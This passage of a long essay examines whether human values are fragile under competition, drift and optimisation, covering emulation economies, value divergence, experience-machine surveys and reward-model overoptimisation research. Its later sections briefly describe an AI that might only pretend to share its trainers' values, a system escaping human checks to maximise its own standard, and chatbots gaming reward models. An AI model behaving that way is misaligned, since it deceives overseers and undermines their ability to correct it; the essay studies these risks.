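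The difference in timing removes some of the conflict between Hanson and the pessimists. His book covers only a year or two by the calendar, although ems running at 1,000 times human speed would experience it as a millennium or two. If their economy doubled every month, there would be about 24 doublings in two years, and the 1% handicap would reduce the leisured share only from 50% to 44%. With a doubling every week, it would fall to about 26%. Ems could therefore still enjoy many unprofitable things when the book ends and lose them later. (Caplan thinks monthly doubling is wildly improbable. Slower growth would give people more calendar time to intervene, but it wouldn't change how much selection happens in each doubling.)

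Biological humans might preserve some unselected values, since Hanson expects them to retire rich from their investments. Caplan points out that their position would be precarious. If each generation of ems had even a 0.5% chance of seizing human property, and a hundred generations passed in a calendar year, the chance of a seizure that year would be about 40%. Hanson answered that he was offering a reasonable hope and could say little about what would follow the age he describes.

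### Enjoyment that can wait

The calculation of the 1% handicap assumes that the leisured copies take their leisure during the race. If they waited until afterwards, they might lose almost nothing.

Shulman has made this argument about space. He imagines two civilisations that set out from neighbouring stars at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill star systems with happy people, while the Locusts want only to spread. The Locusts gain almost no advantage from never stopping to make anyone happy, because the Eudaimonians can wait until their probes reach the most distant galaxies they can before building worthwhile lives. Until then, their probes can behave exactly like Locust probes, except that they carry extra instructions. These might be a billionth of the data on board and slow the probes by perhaps one part in a trillion. Over ten billion light years, they would fall behind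 by a hundredth of a light year.

With unlimited space, even this delay would eventually be fatal, because the faster probes would get ahead and enclose the slower ones. But the universe is expanding, so only a limited number of galaxies can ever be reached, and the race would end while the delay was still negligible. Digital error correction would also protect the instructions far better than genes protect an animal's traits. Shulman had warned in a 2010 paper that competing colonists might burn up almost everything to travel faster. The later argument is that the Eudaimonians could burn just as much near the frontier, then stop when there was nothing left to win.

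Paul Christiano applies the argument to competition in general. Someone who wants a universe of happy people and someone who wants a universe of copies of himself both need resources first. If both plan far enough ahead, they will save, expand and defend themselves in much the same way, so selection will favour neither. Selection has favoured selfish drives in animals because animals can't work backwards from a distant goal and can't reliably pass on their values to their offspring. Among minds that could do both, success would no longer depend on what a mind wanted.

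On this view, selection favours patience. Suppose two equally rich investors each earn 5% a year, but one spends 1% of her wealth annually and the other spends 3%, so their fortunes grow by about 4% and 2% a year. After 200 years the patient investor's heirs own 98% of the total, whatever she wanted the money for. Christiano concludes that the people with the most influence over the world in a thousand years will be those who care today about what happens then. He guesses that a future shaped by humanity's combined long-term interests would be perhaps ten times worse than one shaped by his own values, and probably not a thousand times worse.

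The patience argument shows only that good values need not lose. Fanatics can be patient too, since a sect that wants to fill the universe with monuments to its founder has as much reason to save as a humanitarian does, and it may spend less on comfort in the meantime. People can also shape the distant future without trying to, as when a ruler who thinks no further than next year starts a war or rewrites a constitution and the effects last for centuries. And humanitarians may hesitate to take drastic steps because they worry about the consequences.

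Both arguments also work only if the waiting ends and the Eudaimonians' values survive it. If property is never secure, they have to keep spending on defence and never get to pursue happiness. A civilisation that behaves exactly like the Locusts for billions of years might also come to enjoy spreading for its own sake, unless it stores its goals as carefully as Shulman imagines. Postponing leisure helps an emulation on subsistence wages even less, because it has nothing to save.

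### What pays, what is cheap and what is expensive

We can sort the components of value by how they would affect an emulation's chances of being copied. Evidence supports some of these assignments, but others are little better than guesses.

| Component | Likely effect in a competitive market | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Learning and useful exploration | Pays its way while rivals keep changing the world | Mathematics and experience of markets |
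| Loyalty within small teams | Pays its way | Evidence from human groups and firms |
| Rest and leisure | Pays its way in people, expensive once owners can use fresh copies | Studies of human workers, then inference |
| Freedom from hunger, illness and squalor | Costs little | Follows from living in software, if owners allow it |
| Enjoyment of work | Costs little, and may pay its way | Analogy with today's most productive people |
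| Happiness postponed until a race is over | Costs little | Calculation that assumes stable goals and secure property |
| Humour, music and art | Expensive, unless they help teams or sell | Guesswork |
| Friendship outside work, variety that teaches nothing useful | Expensive | Follows from subsistence wages |
| Consciousness | Unknown | Guesswork |

Components that make a mind more competitive would survive as behaviour but, as with curiosity, perhaps not as things anyone wants for their own sake. An engineer who is loyal because she loves her colleagues may even lose to one who has calculated that loyalty is profitable, if the calculation takes less computing power. As long as the cheapest good workers are complete human brains, loyal workers will probably also love their colleagues. This would become less likely as owners learned to edit brains.

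Selection takes a long time to remove a component of value that puts copies at only a slight disadvantage. If copies that kept leisure started as half the population and had a handicap of a thousandth of a per cent, they would still make up 49.9% of it after 500 doublings. But if copies accidentally lost a component that had no effect on how well they competed, competition wouldn't bring it back, so joy could fade without anyone gaining by it.

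The last row of the table matters most. If consciousness comes with any mind that can do a person's work, the worst that competition can produce is a hard-working world of conscious beings, some of whom might enjoy it. If consciousness takes extra resources that the work doesn't require, Bostrom's empty civilisation becomes a real possibility. Hanson suggests that customers would pay for assistants who seem conscious, which could move consciousness into the first group. But that depends on what customers want, which could change in a market where most customers are software.

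Expensive components of value would most naturally survive through wealth. Copies that own capital can afford music that earns them nothing, just as a landowner in a poor country could keep an orchestra. Governments could also tax emulations to provide leisure for everyone, or limit copying so that wages stayed above subsistence. Shulman objects that a country with such policies would fall behind one without them and, with doubling times of a few weeks, could lose its independence within a few years. The rules would therefore have to cover everyone who might overtake the countries that adopted them.

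Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* offers a more hopeful comparison. Very few ways of shaping metal produce a flying machine, yet aircraft are common because designers were trying to make things fly. Wings evolved more than once because selection favoured animals that had them. People could likewise reach a good future even if very few possible futures are good. But design and selection both favoured flight itself, while competition among emulations favours output. Competition would lead to a good future only where increasing output also did, unless enough people with resources to spare were aiming for a good future directly.

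### Many slightly different owners

One advantage of a single authority is that it could stop the race. Many people still feel safer with power divided among many agents. Carlsmith asks whether people should feel safer if they have no power themselves and every one of those agents has values slightly different from theirs.

He raises the obvious objection himself. If value is fragile and many agents with slightly wrong values divide the universe, one region fills with paperclips, another with staples and another with thumbtacks, which is no better than a universe filled with paperclips alone. Or the agents might bargain so efficiently that they act as one agent with a blend of their values, which brings back the original problem.

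Having many agents may improve the chance that one of them has your values, but the question was about a future where none of them does. Another argument is that rivals prevent each other from going to extremes. Perhaps each agent gets only 90% of what it wants, and the disasters lie in the last 10%. Carlsmith has trouble finding a concrete example of this, and observes that an agent with rivals still picks the best option it has. He takes more seriously the idea that agents who constantly have to deal with each other might create something healthier than any of them would create alone, as happens in an ecosystem, but he says that someone needs to explain how.

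Dividing the universe among the agents does not by itself change how much value the engineer gets on average, but it lowers her risk. Suppose the agents' targets scatter around hers along one dimension, with a standard deviation equal to s, the distance at which she gets 61% of the value. If one agent chosen at random controls everything, she gets 71% on average, but she might get nearly all or nearly nothing. If a million of the agents take equal shares, she gets very close to 71%. This helps her if she dislikes risk, or if each additional good galaxy adds less worth than the one before. If every target is so far away that she gets nothing from any of them, division doesn't help her, and the objection about office supplies is correct.

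Dividing the universe among agents can do better when they neglect different things. Suppose the engineer judges the universe as a whole and needs it to contain both pleasure and novelty. An agent who cares only about pleasure, or only about novelty, would build a universe worth nothing to the engineer. But if one agent of each kind takes half, the universe contains as much of both as she would have chosen. This fails if she needs each life to contain both.

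A convincing case for dividing the universe among many owners would therefore have to show that their errors vary, and that what one neglects another supplies in a form that still has value. Competition makes this harder because it pushes every lineage in the same direction. If making music puts a lineage at a disadvantage, a thousand rival lineages will all tend to drop it, and dividing the universe among them won't bring it back. The case is stronger if the agents settle their borders early and stop competing while they still differ in all the ways that people do. But someone would have to enforce those borders, and anyone able to do that across the universe would be close to the single authority that the division was meant to avoid.

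## Whether people who already differ would value each other's futures

People with slightly different values already live alongside each other. The engineer's neighbours differ from her far more than her copies do, and some of them would be happy to design the same bridge all year. If a small difference in values makes a future worthless, most of her neighbours' ideal futures are already worthless to her, and she would lose little more through drift. If she would be content with most of their futures, anyone who thinks drift is ruinous has to explain why her descendants' differences would do so much more damage.

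Carlsmith follows this thought to its conclusion in *An even deeper atheism* (2024). The atheism of the title is a refusal to trust any mind but one's own with the future. He starts from three assumptions common among people who expect AI to destroy everything of value: that something will optimise the future very hard, that optimising this hard for slightly wrong values gives very different results from optimising for the right ones, and that reflection doesn't lead every mind to the same goals. None of these assumptions is specifically about machines, so they seem to be reasons to distrust other people too.

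The same assumptions imply that a person's later self would waste the universe, since her values can change slightly when she reads a book, falls in love or has indigestion. She could safely give control only to the person she is at this moment. Carlsmith doesn't believe this, and he says Yudkowsky doesn't either. Carlsmith thinks a great many people would create a much better future than one full of paperclips. But someone who accepts the assumptions and rejects the conclusion needs to explain why people's differences in values wouldn't make their futures worthless to one another.

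People start out closer to each other than to any machine, with similar bodies, genes and upbringings, but nobody has shown that this is enough for them to value each other's futures. Soares expects the first AI minds to be a mess of connected kludges, whose behaviour will depend on how they happen to resolve their internal conflicts. Carlsmith points out that this sounds a lot like people. Yudkowsky argues that reality corrects a mind's false beliefs but not its goals, which is also true of people.

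Many human wants are also about particular people. Bob wants a good life for Bob and Sally wants one for Sally, so even if their psychologies were identical, they would want different futures and could fight over something only one of them could have.

A commenter on Carlsmith's essay replies that this kind of argument would make ordinary population growth a disaster, since it fills the world with people whose values differ from ours. The commenter doubts that anyone would be better off on an Earth with 800 million people than on one with 8 billion, despite having a larger share of the power. This is a good reason to think that other people's values do us little harm under present conditions. But as Carlsmith says, people get along partly because checks and balances keep them from finding out what anyone else would do as dictator. The benefits of living among more people are therefore not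 evidence of how much a universe arranged entirely according to one other person's values would be worth.

### Agreement on ordinary cases

People could agree about nearly everything in daily life and still want very different universes. Scott Alexander's *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life* (2018) explains how this could happen, starting with the word "happiness". Scandinavian countries rank highest when researchers ask people to rate their lives from 0 to 10, Latin American countries when they ask how much positive emotion people feel, and African countries when they ask how meaningful people's lives are.

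Children learn the word "happiness" from easier cases, such as a millionaire with a loving family and a prisoner in constant pain. One child might conclude that happiness is mostly satisfaction with life, and another that it is mostly good feelings. Both would say that Costa Rica is happier than North Korea, but they might disagree about whether it is happier than Finland. Alexander thinks two such people could agree on 99.9% of questions about happiness and never discover that they had different concepts.

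He thinks morality is similar. Utilitarians, religious believers and people who live by strict moral rules agree that it is wrong to steal from the poor and good to give to charity. He says that utilitarianism taken to extremes would tile the universe with rats on heroin, while religious morality taken to extremes would have everyone singing praises in giant cubes of semiprecious stone. He compares these systems to two San Francisco Bay Area train lines that share a route from Balboa Park to West Oakland and then end on opposite sides of the map.

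Carlsmith's example involves people who are much more alike: classical and negative utilitarians who think in similar ways and belong to the same blogging communities. Classical utilitarians want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, while negative utilitarians care only, or mainly, about reducing suffering. With unlimited power, the classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss, and the negative utilitarians would empty it.

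The title of Alexander's post comes from a milder phenomenon, in which the person with the strongest arms usually has a good grip but rarely the strongest one. If moral standards were related like this, people could tolerate each other's ideal futures quite well. Suppose the engineer's scores and her neighbour's follow a joint bell curve with a correlation of 0.9. The best of a million options by the neighbour's standard would typically be about 4.9 standard deviations above average. By the engineer's standard, that option would on average be 0.9 × 4.9, or about 4.4, standard deviations above average. Measured from the average option, it would be nine-tenths as good as her own favourite.

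Alexander doubts that morality is this forgiving. He prefers the railway map because a religious believer would find a universe of euphoric nerve tissue abominable, not second best. Both pictures predict agreement about ordinary cases, so we can't choose between them by observing that people agree about theft and charity.

The same split can exist within one person. Alexander wants to satisfy both moral systems even where they diverge, so every future beyond that point seems awful to him. If many people are like this, they may have no settled ideal future to compare with anyone else's. A commenter on his post suggests scoring each future on a common scale under all the moral systems that agree about ordinary life, then choosing the future whose lowest score is highest. A good ordinary world scores reasonably well under all of them, so the chosen future's lowest score would have to be at least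 as high as that world's. It might still score far below the best possible future under each system.

### Whether reflection would bring people together

If enough thought would lead people to the same values, their present disagreements would matter much less. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* considers how likely this is and finds the usual reasons for optimism weak.

People from very different cultures agree that health, wealth and freedom are good, and rival theories of wellbeing give similar advice today. But both kinds of agreement may last only until people are rich and powerful enough to want different things. Someone who cares only about pleasure might then move towards a state of uniform bliss, in which people have hardly any preferences left to satisfy.

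People also have reasons to conform. Polygamy was a defining practice of the Mormon Church until the federal government put the Church under intense pressure. In 1890 the Church's president had a revelation that the practice should stop, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. Pressure of this kind produces agreement, but we can't expect the agreement to last once people no longer need each other's approval.

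Most importantly, hardly anyone has reflected on their values for long. Forethought compares people today to walkers who set out from the same spot and have gone ten metres. They are necessarily still close together, which is little evidence of how close they will be after 100 miles. Two walkers whose directions differ by one degree are 17 centimetres apart after ten metres and nearly three kilometres apart after 100 miles.

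A more hopeful argument is that societies' values have been converging. Forethought cites the World Values Survey, which finds that societies tend to move from traditional and survival values towards secular values and self-expression as they grow richer. But this may be because liberal countries happened to win the important wars, or because liberal values suit industrial economies, an advantage they would lose when human labour lost its economic value. Neither explanation gives a reason to expect convergence to continue.

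The trend itself is also disputed. Jackson and Medvedev (2024), in *Worldwide divergence of values*, compared surveys from 76 countries between 1981 and 2022 and found that values had grown further apart overall, though neighbouring countries had become more alike. Values had diverged most over tolerance and self-expression, especially between rich Western countries and the rest of the world. Countries can therefore move in the same direction and still grow further apart, if some move faster than others.

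Powerful AI advisers could clear up factual mistakes and bad reasoning, which cause much moral disagreement. They could also simulate millions of years of reflection for each person. But each person would still choose where to begin and which kinds of argument to accept. Two people could both end up as classical utilitarians and still disagree about which experiences are best, or which sizes and types of brain produce the most happiness. Forethought sees no reason why they should settle on the same answer if there are no moral facts to guide them.

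People might also ignore what their wiser selves would advise. Suppose you suspect that after countless years of thought you would no longer see why your partner's interests should matter more to you than a stranger's. You would probably still buy your partner a birthday present. If people ignore such advice when they shape the future, the result may fall short of the values they would hold on reflection.

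Forethought therefore doubts the common view that humans would converge with each other but not with aliens or AI systems. Shared human preferences seem too weak to lead everyone to exactly the same values. If something about the world did make people converge, such as much better arguments for one moral view, it might lead aliens and AI systems to the same values too. Being human would then be much less of a safeguard than Grace and Mowshowitz suppose.

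However, the argument depends on the claim in *No Easy Eutopia* that the target is very narrow. On the curve used earlier for changed targets, if two people's targets ended up slightly different, a universe that was perfect by one person's standard would still have most of the attainable value by the other's. They would need to agree exactly only if value is fragile, so doubts about perfect convergence can't also serve as evidence that value is fragile.

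### Whether there is enough for everyone

People who never come to agree could still all do well if their wants levelled off. Selfish wants may be one example, since a person can enjoy only so many houses and holidays. Someone who becomes a billion times richer might therefore spend most of the money on other people, even if she cares about them only slightly.

Today's billionaires provide little support for this. Forethought estimates that they own about $16 trillion, which would yield about $800 billion a year at a 5% return, and that they give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that income. Some selfish wants may also never level off. A person might want 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000 years, or might always want to collect more galaxies. Carlsmith calls the assumption that selfish wants will fade or reach a limit convenient, and asks why people couldn't give an AI's values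 limits too if limits help so much.

Another hope is that people with different values could divide up space. The 20 billion galaxies within our descendants' reach come to about two and a half for each person now alive. If one galaxy could give each person nearly everything they wanted, people with very different tastes could all have excellent futures by their own standards. For example, people who want endlessly repeated bliss could have it in their own galaxies without preventing Yudkowsky from having a future in which people still get bored.

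This would work well for people who care only about what happens in their own part of the universe. But someone who hates suffering will still hate it in a neighbour's galaxy, and someone who thinks each additional happy life adds as much value as the last will want the neighbour's galaxies as well. Levelling off makes differences in what people like much less dangerous, but it helps less with differences in what they can't stand.

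### What trade could add

Even people who want everything can often gain by bargaining. In Forethought's example, one group would be content with a pleasant utopia in the Milky Way, while a much smaller group wants to create as much happiness as possible anywhere. The first group keeps the Milky Way, the second gets all the other galaxies, and both end up with close to the best future they could imagine.

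They could also produce something that both sides value. Suppose a hedonist and a lover of wisdom each own half the universe, and the value each can create is proportional to the resources used. If each uses her half only for her own goal, she gets 50% of what she could have had with the whole universe. But if they can use both halves to create people who are 90% as happy as the happiest possible and 90% as wise as the wisest possible, each gets 90%.

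People with similar values may gain less from trade than people whose values differ more. Forethought imagines Annie and Bob, who both think worship is the most important thing but worship different gods. Neither values the other's kind of worship, and they can't combine the two kinds. Each would find it easier to bargain with an environmentalist. This is a serious problem if drift gradually changes what descendants mean by a value, because they may end up wanting the same resources for slightly different purposes.

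Not every changed target causes this problem. The engineer's copies cared only whether a problem *felt* new, but really new problems usually feel new too, so real novelty would satisfy both her and the copies. She would only have to compensate them for the extra resources it takes.

Forethought regards trade as the most realistic route to a very good future, but there are several obstacles. People could make threats instead of offers. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, Alice could threaten to mistreat large numbers of them unless he pays her. Even if people used only a small share of the universe's resources to carry out such threats, they could destroy much of the future's value in the eyes of anyone who thinks bad things count for more than good ones. People who want to bargain for a good future also need something to bargain with. If one person in a million had the right values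 and a thousand people chosen at random controlled everything, the chance that the group included such a person would be only about one in a thousand.

MacAskill once put the expected worth of the future, if humanity survives, at less than 1% of what it could be. After working through these arguments, he now puts it at 5% to 10%.

Trade also resolves differences between neighbours much better than differences between generations. The engineer can bargain with people who are alive, but she may be long dead by the time her copies have drifted, and will then have nothing to offer them. She could try to bind them in advance. Forethought expects advanced AI to make unbreakable contracts possible, which might let her leave her wealth to whichever copies still built what she wanted. Without some such arrangement, the wishes of earlier generations would count only as far as later ones cared about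 them.

### Who would enter the experience machine

The argument so far has relied on imagined people. Philosophers have been asking about Nozick's experience machine for decades, so surveys can show how far real people disagree about at least one of Yudkowsky's critical components, contact with reality.

Nozick presumed that nearly everyone would refuse to enter the experience machine. In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (2014), Weijers asked first-year marketing and philosophy students whether they would enter, and most refused. But people may prefer whatever life they already have, which is called status quo bias. Felipe De Brigard had therefore reversed the question in 2010, asking 72 American students to imagine learning that they were already in a machine. In the version quoted in *a response to experience machine* (2022), an official apologises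 for connecting the wrong person. The reader can stay and forget the conversation, or go back to real life. De Brigard told one group nothing about that life, another that it was in a maximum-security prison, and another that it was the life of a multimillionaire artist in Monaco.

Weijers tried to remove the bias differently, by asking what would be best for Boris, a stranger who had spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, and had enjoyed the machine much more. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, kept Boris but made the two lives equally enjoyable. Weijers (2018), in *Experience Machine Experiments*, returned to asking what people would choose for themselves, and added a version in which all their family and friends had already entered machines of their own.

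| Choice | People asked | Share choosing reality |
|---|---|---|
| Enter Nozick's machine or stay out | 79 students | 84% |
| Stay in the machine or leave for an undescribed life | 24 students | 54% |
| Stay or leave for prison | 24 students | 13% |
| Stay or leave for a rich life in Monaco | 24 students | 50% |
| For Boris, when the machine is more enjoyable | About 80 students | 45% |
| For Boris, when both lives are equally enjoyable | 81 online workers | 90% |
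| Enter a much more enjoyable machine or stay out | 140 online workers | 58% |
| The same, after family and friends have entered their own | 101 online workers | 32% |

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* says that the share choosing reality dropped to 13% when De Brigard reversed the scenario, but that figure comes from students who were told they were in prison in real life. The Chronicle of Higher Education reported that 54% of those who knew nothing about their real lives chose reality, which is a fairer comparison. The difference between Weijers's 84% and De Brigard's 54% is still large, but they asked different students, and with only 24 people in a group, the true figure for De Brigard's could easily be anywhere from 35% to 72%.

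Wording also matters. In another version, De Brigard added that life outside was not at all like the life the person had known, and 59% chose to stay. Basil Smith put more emphasis on having to start again and asked a more varied group of people in two countries, and 71% chose to stay.

Status quo bias seems to explain only part of the shift. Weijers's students' answers about Nozick's machine and their answers about Boris differ by about 40 percentage points. Weijers attributes 16 of these points to removing various distractions from the story, 12 to choosing for a stranger, and 12 to removing the status quo. De Brigard still favours the psychological explanation. In *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025), he adds that people find meaning and fulfilment in virtual worlds such as Second Life.

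In Rowland's study, 73 of 81 people chose reality for Boris, which seems to show that people value it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that participants could not answer that the two lives were equally good. But Rowland asked them to explain their choices, and only one of the 73 said that it made no difference. A better objection is that Boris gave up nothing by living in reality, so even someone who was 99% sure that only pleasure matters would have a reason to choose it, in case reality matters too.

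If people judge a life by its pleasure plus a fixed bonus for contact with reality, they will choose reality whenever the pleasures are equal, however small the bonus. They will choose the machine when it offers enough extra pleasure. This would explain why 90% chose reality for Boris in Rowland's version and only 45% did in Weijers's. Rowland thinks many people hold a view like this. About half of Weijers's students apparently didn't multiply pleasure by contact with reality, because then no amount of pleasure could have made up for the machine's lack of contact.

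Carlsmith says that he moves in strange circles, but his friends who would accept simulated lives are therefore less unusual than he suggests. In Weijers's 2018 survey, 42% of people would have entered a machine that gave them a much more enjoyable life, and 68% would have done so once their families had gone. The increase suggests that much of what people want from reality is other people. Emulations in a shared virtual city would have each other, unlike Yudkowsky's deceived mind, which has no real friends. None of these surveys included the option of a shared simulated world.

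People were also more willing to enter the machine if they were interested in virtual reality or had felt depressed during the past week. Weijers tested many possible influences and hadn't yet corrected for their number, so some of these patterns may be due to chance. If the link with depression is real, a bad week might change a person's standard for a good future, as Carlsmith's joke about indigestion implies.

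Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven replaced the experience machine with a pill that gives people good feelings their lives haven't earned, without changing what they perceive. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 29% of people would enter the machine, but 53% would take the pill. This pill is fairly close to the one Greg Stock proposed to Yudkowsky, though the question didn't mention giving up any real discoveries.

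Many participants seem to have answered a different question from the one in the story. About a third of the students who refused Nozick's machine in Weijers's study rejected some part of the description, for example by worrying that the machine would break. Others said they had responsibilities, although Nozick had asked them to set these aside. *The experience machine and the expertise defense* (Löhr 2018) found evidence against the idea that philosophers' training protects them from such mistakes. It found signs of similar errors in 46% of the philosophers who chose reality and 39% of the non-philosophers who did. Some participants who refused the machine for themselves would have advised a stranger to enter it permanently.

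These surveys also don't directly test the fragility claim, because they measure a trade-off within one life. Weijers asked people what would be best for themselves or for Boris, and told them to ignore the effects on everyone else. A woman might enter the machine after a hard life and still be horrified by a universe in which everyone had done so and nobody knew anyone else. Another might refuse the machine for herself but think that a trillion blissful lives inside machines would be wonderful. In *Experience Machines, Conflicting Intuitions and the Bipartite Characterization of Well-being*, Stevenson (2018) discusses how hedonists have used these results to deny that most people prefer reality. The results do undermine Nozick's expectation that nearly everyone would refuse the machine.

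### Variety, kindness and the societies people want

Researchers have also asked about variety, the other main component of Yudkowsky's examples. In *Happiness, Meaning, and Psychological Richness*, Oishi, Choi, Koo and colleagues (2020) asked people in nine countries whether, if they could have only one, they would choose a happy life, a meaningful life or a "psychologically rich" life, full of varied and interesting experiences that change how a person sees the world. In every country most people chose happiness or meaning. The share who chose the rich life ranged from roughly 7% to 17%.

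A forced choice shows which option people put first, but it is weak evidence of how much they would mind losing another completely. Everyone would choose food over music, but many would still think a world without music was much poorer. The people who chose a happy life probably imagined one with some variety, and nobody asked them whether they would accept the same happy hour repeated for ever.

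The psychologist Shalom Schwartz found a similar ranking with a different method. He asked people how important various values were as guiding principles in their lives. In *Value Hierarchies Across Cultures* (2001), Schwartz and Anat Bardi compared the answers of teachers and students in more than 50 countries and of representative samples in 13. Benevolence, or caring about the people one is close to, was consistently near the top. Power and stimulation (excitement, novelty and challenge) were near the bottom.

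These rankings suggest that many people would mind a modest loss of novelty less than Yudkowsky would, and much less than they would mind a loss of kindness. They probably wouldn't much mind copies who gave up nine hours of leisure for variety instead of ten. But each value's rank is an average, and even two people who both put benevolence first can disagree about whether it extends to strangers, animals or software.

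Anthropologists have found even stronger agreement about how people should treat each other. Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019), in *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, searched the ethnographic records of 60 societies for comments on seven kinds of behaviour: helping relatives, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing things fairly and respecting other people's property. In 961 of the 962 passages that showed whether people thought the behaviour was good or bad, they thought it was good.

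This is impressive evidence that human morality has a common core, and it should reassure anyone who fears that ordinary cultural change can produce any values at all. But all seven behaviours help people live together, as we would expect if people approved of them because they are useful. The agreement might not last among beings who had no need to cooperate. It also doesn't settle the hard cases. Nearly every society considers it good to help relatives and to divide things fairly, but people have argued for thousands of years about what to do when the two conflict.

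Bain, Hornsey and colleagues (2013) came closer to the question about descendants. In *Collective Futures*, they asked people what society would be like in 2050 if, for example, it had legalised marijuana or dealt with climate change. Support for the change today was most consistently associated with expecting people in the future to be warmer and more moral. Expected changes in technology, wealth or crime were less consistently associated with support.

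If this reflects what people care about in general, they might accept many strange customs in their descendants as long as they were kind. This would fit Hanson's ladder of abstraction, with kindness on one of the higher rungs. But the participants were imagining recognisable people only a few decades later, and disagreed about policies they could read about in a newspaper. They weren't choosing between kind people who never tire of repeating one perfect afternoon and less kind people who keep making discoveries.

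More surveys of the same kind might not reveal a dangerous difference. If two people agree on 99.9% of ordinary questions, as in Alexander's example, there is about a 90% chance that they would give identical answers to a hundred such questions chosen at random. Asking only about extreme cases would work better, but people find these cases hardest to imagine and have thought about them least, so their first answers may be a poor guide to what they would say after a year of thought.

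## What experiments with learned objectives show

Researchers can study a small version of the problem on a computer. They train a system to predict what people want, which gives them a roughly correct standard. Then they search harder and harder for things that score well by it, and check how good those things really are. If claim (c) is right that almost any small error is ruinous, the results should soon become worthless. If they get only somewhat worse, that counts against (c), at least for searches of that strength.

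### Ordinary faces and extreme ones

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) extended her comparison between values and faces to the output of image generators. She printed eight faces from a website that shows computer-generated people, without picking the best ones. Almost none of the faces on the site look badly wrong, though the worst she remembered seeing was made of neon green goo. Grace thinks an AI that learned her values as well as these systems have learned faces might act on them better than she does.

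Grace also gives a reason to think a small error would be tolerable. People partly learn their values from examples too, so the differences between people may be about as large as a trained system's errors. Even one person might reach different conclusions depending on how their reflection went. A system whose errors were no larger than these differences would be no worse, on average, than another person in charge. Grace admits that nobody knows how small the errors must be. She also admits that a system might only pretend to have learned the values its trainers wanted, in which case its real values could be almost anything.

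The extremal Goodhart reply is about extreme cases, so testing it means finding the image that a recognition system scores as the *most* facelike.

According to *What do we learn from inverting CLIP models?* (2024), people who adjust an image to maximise a classifier's score have to add other constraints to keep it from becoming meaningless noise. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) notes that this process produces uninterpretable images when the model has not been trained to resist such manipulation.

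However, the result depends on the search method. In *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, Fort and Whitaker (2025) used CLIP, a system that scores how well a picture matches a caption. When they adjusted the pixels directly, they got noise that CLIP scored as an excellent match. They then built each picture from layers of different sharpness, from a single block of colour up to full detail, and adjusted all the layers together while adding noise and randomly shifting the picture. Still using CLIP, they now got recognisable volcanoes and winter streets in Cambridge.

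CLIP had evidently learned a lot about what volcanoes look like, so no important component was missing from its standard. But it gave high scores to both volcanoes and noise, and the search method determined which one appeared. Fort and Whitaker also had to penalise pictures that contained writing, because the search would otherwise tend to produce pictures that spelled out the caption. The learned standard produced good pictures only with help from people who could recognise the bad ones.

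The images a generator rates most probable can look abnormal, as a classifier's top-scoring face does. *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists* (Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg, 2024) searched for the most probable images under several generators and found blank images, blurry ones and cartoon-like ones, although the training data contained no cartoons. In a generator trained on faces, an image's probability correlated strongly with how little detail it had.

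If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most likely sequence of 100 tosses is all heads, though it would occur less than once in 10²² attempts. Each mixed sequence is less likely than all heads, but there are far more of them. A generator that samples therefore gives a normal mixture, while a search for the most probable sequence gives all heads. So even a perfect model of what is typical can produce something very untypical, with hardly any variety, if someone uses it to find an extreme.

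Grace's faces show that learning from examples can capture details that a written list would miss, but the noise images show that a standard can capture those details and still be unsafe to maximise.

Grace answered the reply in *Katja Grace on Slowing Down AI*, an episode of the podcast Hear This Idea. She said that if the maximised image looks wrong and another image looks right, people will use the one that looks right. One of the hosts agreed that this works while people can check, but worried about a system powerful enough to escape their checks and maximise its own standard. Grace said she could see why that would be concerning. Their disagreement was then mostly about whether anyone would run the extreme search and act on its result, which can't be settled by looking at a picture of a face.

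### Pursuing a learned score

The best measurements come from training chatbots to score well by a reward model, a system that predicts which answers people prefer. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured what happens when this training goes too far.

Gao and colleagues used a large reward model in place of human judges, because collecting enough human judgments would have cost too much. They treated its score, which they called the gold score, as the truth. They then trained smaller reward models to imitate it, using up to 90,000 comparisons between answers. Next they optimized for a small model's score, either by generating n answers and keeping the one with the highest score, or by reinforcement learning, which repeatedly adjusts the chatbot towards answers that score well. With both methods, the gold score rose at first and then fell,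 even as the small model's score kept rising.

Two formulas fitted the gold score well:

best of n: gold score = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β ln d)

Here d measures how far the chatbot's answers have moved from where they started. It is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. α describes the early gains, and β describes how quickly errors reduce them. The original chatbot scores zero.

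Suppose that α is 1 and β is 0.25. With the best-of-n method, the gold score then peaks at 1 when d is 2, which means choosing the best of about 150 answers. It returns to zero when d is 4, which means choosing the best of about 24 million. These values of α and β are invented, but Gao and colleagues tested the formula itself. They chose it using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

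Independent errors that followed a bell curve would only have slowed the gains, without causing a fall. So either some errors must have been much larger than a bell curve would produce, like the tenant's listings with a missing zero, or the two scores must have diverged among extreme answers. The experiment is decent evidence that learned standards suffer from something like extremal Goodhart.

Zero on this scale is the original chatbot, which could already answer questions. A chatbot that falls back to zero has lost everything it gained from the reward model, but that isn't evidence that it has become worthless.

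### Attempts to stop the decline

Gao and colleagues got higher gold scores from larger reward models and from more data, though with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models learned almost nothing. They also tried penalising the chatbot for moving away from its original behaviour. In their setting this was no better than stopping training early, because the penalty didn't change the gold score at any given distance from that behaviour.

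Some methods skip the separate reward model and train the chatbot directly on people's preferences. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same rise and fall with these methods, and one of Gao's formulas described it well. Correcting for the tendency to reward long answers didn't solve the problem and may have made it worse.

The decline still appears in work from 2026, such as *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*. In one of its examples, a reward model meant to recognise good answers had accidentally learned to reward apologies instead, so the target had changed. The chatbot got high scores by apologising, and kept doing so until its training collapsed.

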